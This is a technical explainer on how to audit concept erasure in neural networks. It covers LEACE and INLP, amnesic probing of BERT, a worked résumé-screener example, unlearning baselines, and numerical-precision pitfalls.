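The first type of probe that recovers the concept after erasure suggests how it is now encoded. If the original probe fails and a new linear probe works, the linear encoding has probably changed direction. If linear probes fail and a nonlinear one works, the layer encodes the concept nonlinearly. Applying LEACE at block 9 of DINOv2 gave the second result, and probes at later layers showed that the network could make the concept linearly decodable again.

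A different model can't show whether the screener still represents gender, because it may infer gender from a résumé regardless of what the screener does with that information. That model can detect a mention of gender in a résumé, as Fel and colleagues point out, but it can't show whether the mention affects the score. This level of testing is more useful for concepts that appear in the output, such as harmful content in a language model's answers.

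The five levels may not catch everything. A network might spread a concept over several layers or token positions, and detecting that would probably require a different kind of probe.

### Accuracy after a fresh erasure

All five levels test whether the concept can be read from the representation. Fel and colleagues test whether the model uses it by fitting a new eraser to the current representation, applying it without further training, and measuring task accuracy. They compare this accuracy with the best attainable without the concept.

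The table applies these tests to the five-seed experiments with a small residual network, late in training.

| Test | Fixed eraser | Eraser refitted every 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| New linear probe, R² | 1.00 | 0.12–0.27 |
| Nonlinear probe, R² | about 1.00 | 0.95–0.96 |
| Accuracy just after a fresh erasure | 57–60% | 78.8–79.0% |
| Best accuracy without the concept | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| Conclusion | Uses a linear encoding | Uses a nonlinear code |

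The nonlinear score for the fixed eraser follows from the linear one, because a nonlinear probe can also compute a weighted sum.

The refitted eraser looks much better than the fixed one on the linear probe alone, but the network reaches 79 per cent accuracy with it, which would be impossible without the concept. The network also scored about 79 per cent with the fixed eraser, until a fresh erasure removed the linear encoding it depended on.

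If accuracy was already 60.8 per cent before the fresh erasure and doesn't change afterwards, the test provides no evidence that the network uses the concept. If accuracy falls well below 60.8 per cent, the erasure has damaged the core features or disrupted the layers that use them, so the size of the drop overstates how much the network relies on the concept.

The best accuracy achievable without the concept is usually unknown. Fel and colleagues could calculate it because they generated the labels themselves. With real data, an engineer would have to train a reference model without access to the concept. If that model is poor, a good model will exceed its accuracy and appear to use the concept even if it doesn't.

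Comparing accuracy with and without a concept can't show whether the concept has been removed if it adds nothing to accuracy. In the Waterbirds training images, the bird alone determines the label, so the best possible accuracy is the same with and without the background. A useful test needs examples that break the usual pairing of bird and background, such as waterbirds on land.

Kumar and colleagues use such examples to calculate a spuriousness score:

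ψ = |1 − A/A*|

A is the model's accuracy on the examples that break the association, and A* is the accuracy of a reference classifier that doesn't use the concept. The reference is trained on data in which the concept has only one value, such as résumés from men only. If the model scores 60 per cent and the reference 80 per cent, ψ is 0.25. Because of the absolute value, a model that is more accurate than the reference also gets a positive score, so reporting both accuracies is useful.

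Changing the concept directly in the input is a simpler test, when it is possible. Kumar and colleagues built an artificial text task where they could do this by changing sentence length. The resulting change in the classifier's predictions correlated at 0.83 with the spuriousness score. For most concepts in real text, though, nobody knows exactly which words to change.

### Amnesic probing

A more common test is to delete a concept from a trained model and see how much worse the model performs. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied this test to BERT, using INLP to remove a linguistic property from the representations that feed the word-prediction layer. For each property, they ran INLP until a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting it was within one percentage point of the accuracy from always guessing the most common class.

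They added two controls:

- One deletes the same number of random directions, to show how much damage comes from deleting directions of any kind.
- The other gives the correct label back to the model as a vector of 32 numbers and retrains the word-prediction layer. If performance recovers, the missing label is enough to account for the damage.

The table shows word-prediction accuracy in per cent. Accuracy was about 94 per cent without any deletion, because BERT's input included the word it had to predict.

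| Property | Directions deleted | Random deletion | Property deleted | Label given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 | 73.8 |
| Part of speech, detailed | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 | 92.7 |
| Part of speech, broad | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 | 97.3 |
| Named entity | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 | 96.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 | 96.9 |

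Linear probes identified where phrases started and ended with 83 to 85 per cent accuracy, against about 59 per cent for always guessing the more common class. Yet deleting this information didn't hurt word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used it in earlier layers. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with how much deletion hurt word prediction.

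The evidence that BERT uses broad parts of speech is fairly strong, since deleting them lowered accuracy by 32 points and random deletion lowered it by only 4. The evidence for grammatical relations is weak, because INLP deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions and random deletion was almost as destructive. When the researchers hid the word BERT had to predict, both deletions reduced accuracy to 4.67 per cent, so that comparison doesn't show whether BERT uses grammatical relations.

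The kind of mistake a model makes after erasure can be more informative than the number. Erasing information about broad parts of speech from BERT lowered its accuracy at predicting hidden determiners, such as "the", from 82 to 17 per cent, but its accuracy on hidden nouns fell only from 43 to 34 per cent. BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, the number for which it predicted a noun or verb rose from 200 to 3,982. We would expect such mistakes from a model without part-of-speech information.

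Later layers can also make a deleted property readable again, as in the astronomy model, so the results depend on which layer it is deleted from. When Elazar and colleagues deleted broad part-of-speech categories from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, new probes in later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below normal. When they deleted them from a later layer, the scores fell by 17 to 46 points.

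### A model that never used the concept can fail the test

Kumar and colleagues object that amnesic probing can show a large drop in task performance even if the model never used the concept. A probe trained to detect the concept may also rely on correlated task features, in which case deleting the probe's direction damages those features too.

This can happen even when the concept has its own features that predict it perfectly. Suppose a screener's representation is (q, g), where q is the applicant's qualification and g is a gender signal, positive for women and negative for men. The screener hires everyone with a positive q and ignores g, so all its decisions are correct.

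Half the applicants have a weak gender signal, with g = 1 or g = −1. Among them, all the women are qualified and all the men are unqualified. The other half have a strong signal, with g = 3 or g = −3, and qualification is unrelated to gender.

A max-margin probe puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. The nearest applicants are at a distance of 1 if the probe uses g alone, and 1.41 if it uses q + g. The probe therefore gives qualification as much weight as gender, even though g alone predicts gender perfectly. Kumar and colleagues prove that, in general, such a probe uses task features whenever those features separate the concept among the examples nearest the boundary.

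One round of INLP deletes the direction (1, 1) and changes the first activation to (q − g)/2. The next table shows what the unchanged screener then receives, and its last column gives the result of LEACE fitted to the same applicants.

| Applicant | q | g | After one INLP round | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified woman, weak signal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Unqualified man, weak signal | −1 | −1 | 0 | −0.62 |
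| Qualified woman, strong signal | 1 | 3 | −1 | 0.21 |
| Unqualified woman, strong signal | −1 | 3 | −2 | −1.44 |
| Qualified man, strong signal | 1 | −3 | 2 | 1.44 |
| Unqualified man, strong signal | −1 | −3 | 1 | −0.21 |

After the INLP round, the screener hires every man with a strong gender signal and rejects every woman with one. It can't classify the other applicants, and if it guesses, its overall accuracy falls from 100 to 50 per cent. An experimenter who looked only at this drop would conclude that the screener had been using gender before the deletion, when it started doing so only afterwards.

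Giving the label back doesn't reveal the mistake. If the experimenter supplies each applicant's gender and retrains the head, the head can apply different thresholds to men and women and recover all the correct decisions. The control then seems to confirm that the screener had lost gender information. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that the deletion may remove unrelated properties even when performance recovers, and they had already warned that their probes could rely on correlated features.

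Kumar and colleagues tested INLP on classifiers that had never used the concept. They trained each classifier on data in which the concept had only one value, froze it, and then applied INLP fitted to data in which the task and the concept were correlated. In the artificial text task, accuracy eventually fell to 50 per cent at every level of correlation, and fell faster when the correlation was stronger.

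On the contradiction task, the same collapse occurred at every level of correlation between the task and the concept except zero. The damage therefore depended on that correlation, whereas deleting enough directions of any kind would eventually ruin a classifier regardless of it.

Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. In the artificial task, when the two labels agreed on 80 per cent of examples, the classifier had become more sensitive to sentence length by the time its accuracy began to fall. At that point, changing the length altered its predicted probability by about 25 per cent.

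LEACE does less damage in the screener example. It leaves every decision correct, but it changes the scores, and a qualified woman with a strong gender signal now scores far below a qualified man who also has a strong gender signal. Any successful linear eraser has to change the scores here, because women have a higher average q than men and linear guardedness requires every linear score to have the same average for both.

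A drop in task performance after erasure shows that the model used something linearly related to the concept, which may not be the concept itself. Fitting the eraser to data in which the task and the concept are uncorrelated reduces this ambiguity, though other correlated features may remain. As a sanity check, Kumar and colleagues propose applying a removal method to a classifier that doesn't use the concept, and rejecting the method if the classifier starts using it.

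### When chance is the wrong baseline

By definition, a concept is linearly guarded when no linear probe can predict it better than a constant guess. That baseline can be wrong for a broader claim, such as that a network retains nothing it learned about the concept. If qualification and gender agree for 80 per cent of applicants, a probe can predict gender with 80 per cent accuracy from qualification alone, so that accuracy doesn't prove that gender's own features remain. Kumar and colleagues point out that it doesn't prove they are gone either, because the probe might be using them.

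A probe may also be able to read a concept from a network that was never trained on examples of it. A network trained without pictures of horses still learns about legs, fur and grass from other pictures, and a new probe may use these features to recognise horses. Nonlinear probes could read the erased concept even in untrained residual networks.

Research on machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data, offers a better baseline, which is a model retrained from scratch without that data. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, compare unlearned models with this baseline. Their main experiment removed one class from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They retrained ten models with different random seeds, because two models trained on the same data also differ.

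One of their measures was membership inference, an attack used to infer whether an example was in the training data. Another was centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the geometry of two sets of representations and equals 1 when they differ at most by rotation and overall scale. The table gives results for the forgotten class. The CKA column shows the average similarity to the retrained models.

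| Model | Accuracy | Membership inference | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.65% | 81.1% | 0.580 |
| Another retrained model | 0% | 26.3% | 0.800 |
| Unlearned with SCRUB | 0% | 40.2% | 0.517 |
| Unlearned with Amnesiac | 0% | 4.2% | 0.087 |
| Unlearned with SSD | 0% | 4.9% | 0.603 |

A model retrained without the class scores 26.3 per cent on membership inference, so the target is that score rather than zero. Amnesiac and SSD come closest to zero, which puts them far below the target. The realistic target for CKA is about 0.8 rather than 1, because even retrained models don't match one another perfectly.

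To decide whether a difference is larger than ordinary variation, Yong and colleagues repeatedly resampled the retrained models. They counted an unlearned model as inconsistent with retraining if it fell outside the retrained models' range in at least 95 per cent of the resamples. They don't treat a model inside the range as proof of complete forgetting, because their measures could miss a difference.

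An engineer could set a similar baseline for the screener by training several copies on data without gender information and fitting the same probes to each. This would be expensive for a large language model. Comparing against this baseline also tests a different property from linear guardedness. A successful linear eraser can push a linear probe's performance below the level it reaches on the retrained copies, in which case the erased network would satisfy linear guardedness but would not resemble a network that had never learned the concept.

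### Errors in the audit itself

A weak probe can miss information that a faulty eraser left behind. Sharma and Khattar (2026), in *A Rank-One Bypass of Fixed Linear Erasure*, tested LEACE on features from ResNet-18, an image network, using pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. A linear probe trained by gradient descent had an accuracy of about 0.51, close to chance. A linear probe computed directly from a formula, with both the eraser and the probe in single precision (about seven significant digits), reached 0.83 to 0.96 on the same features.

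The cause was rounding. In single precision, LEACE left a tiny but consistent difference between the classes along a direction in which the features hardly varied. A probe can read a difference of one millionth if the noise in that direction is smaller still, but it needs an enormous weight to do so. The formula can compute that weight directly, while gradient descent starting from small weights may take far too long to reach it.

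The directly computed probe scored about 0.51 when both computations used double precision, which stores about 16 digits. It also scored about 0.51 in three less precise formats, whose coarser rounding scrambled the tiny difference. Sharma and Khattar recommend fitting erasers in double precision and auditing them with a probe computed from the formula. They changed the precision of the eraser and the probe together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

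Double precision doesn't help with new data. On examples not used to fit the eraser, a linear probe still reached 0.585 to 0.598, because their class averages differ slightly from those of the fitting sample.

Small differences add up when there are many activations. Suppose that both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance, and that the fitting sample contains n examples of each class with d activations. The best possible linear probe then has an accuracy on new data of roughly

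Φ(√(d/2n))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 512 activations, as in ResNet-18, this gives 64 per cent for 2,000 examples per class and 55 per cent for 20,000. A probe fitted to limited data would do somewhat worse. An accuracy near 60 per cent on new data can therefore come from too small a fitting sample, and a larger one should reduce it.

The timing of an audit also matters if the network is still training. Right after a refit, a linear probe scores near chance because the eraser has just equalised the averages, so we learn little about training from the result. In the five-seed experiments, Fel and colleagues measured just before each refit, when the network had had the most time to rebuild the concept.

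Even a careful audit applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Sharma and Khattar show that a guarantee about a model's current features does not cover later edited versions.
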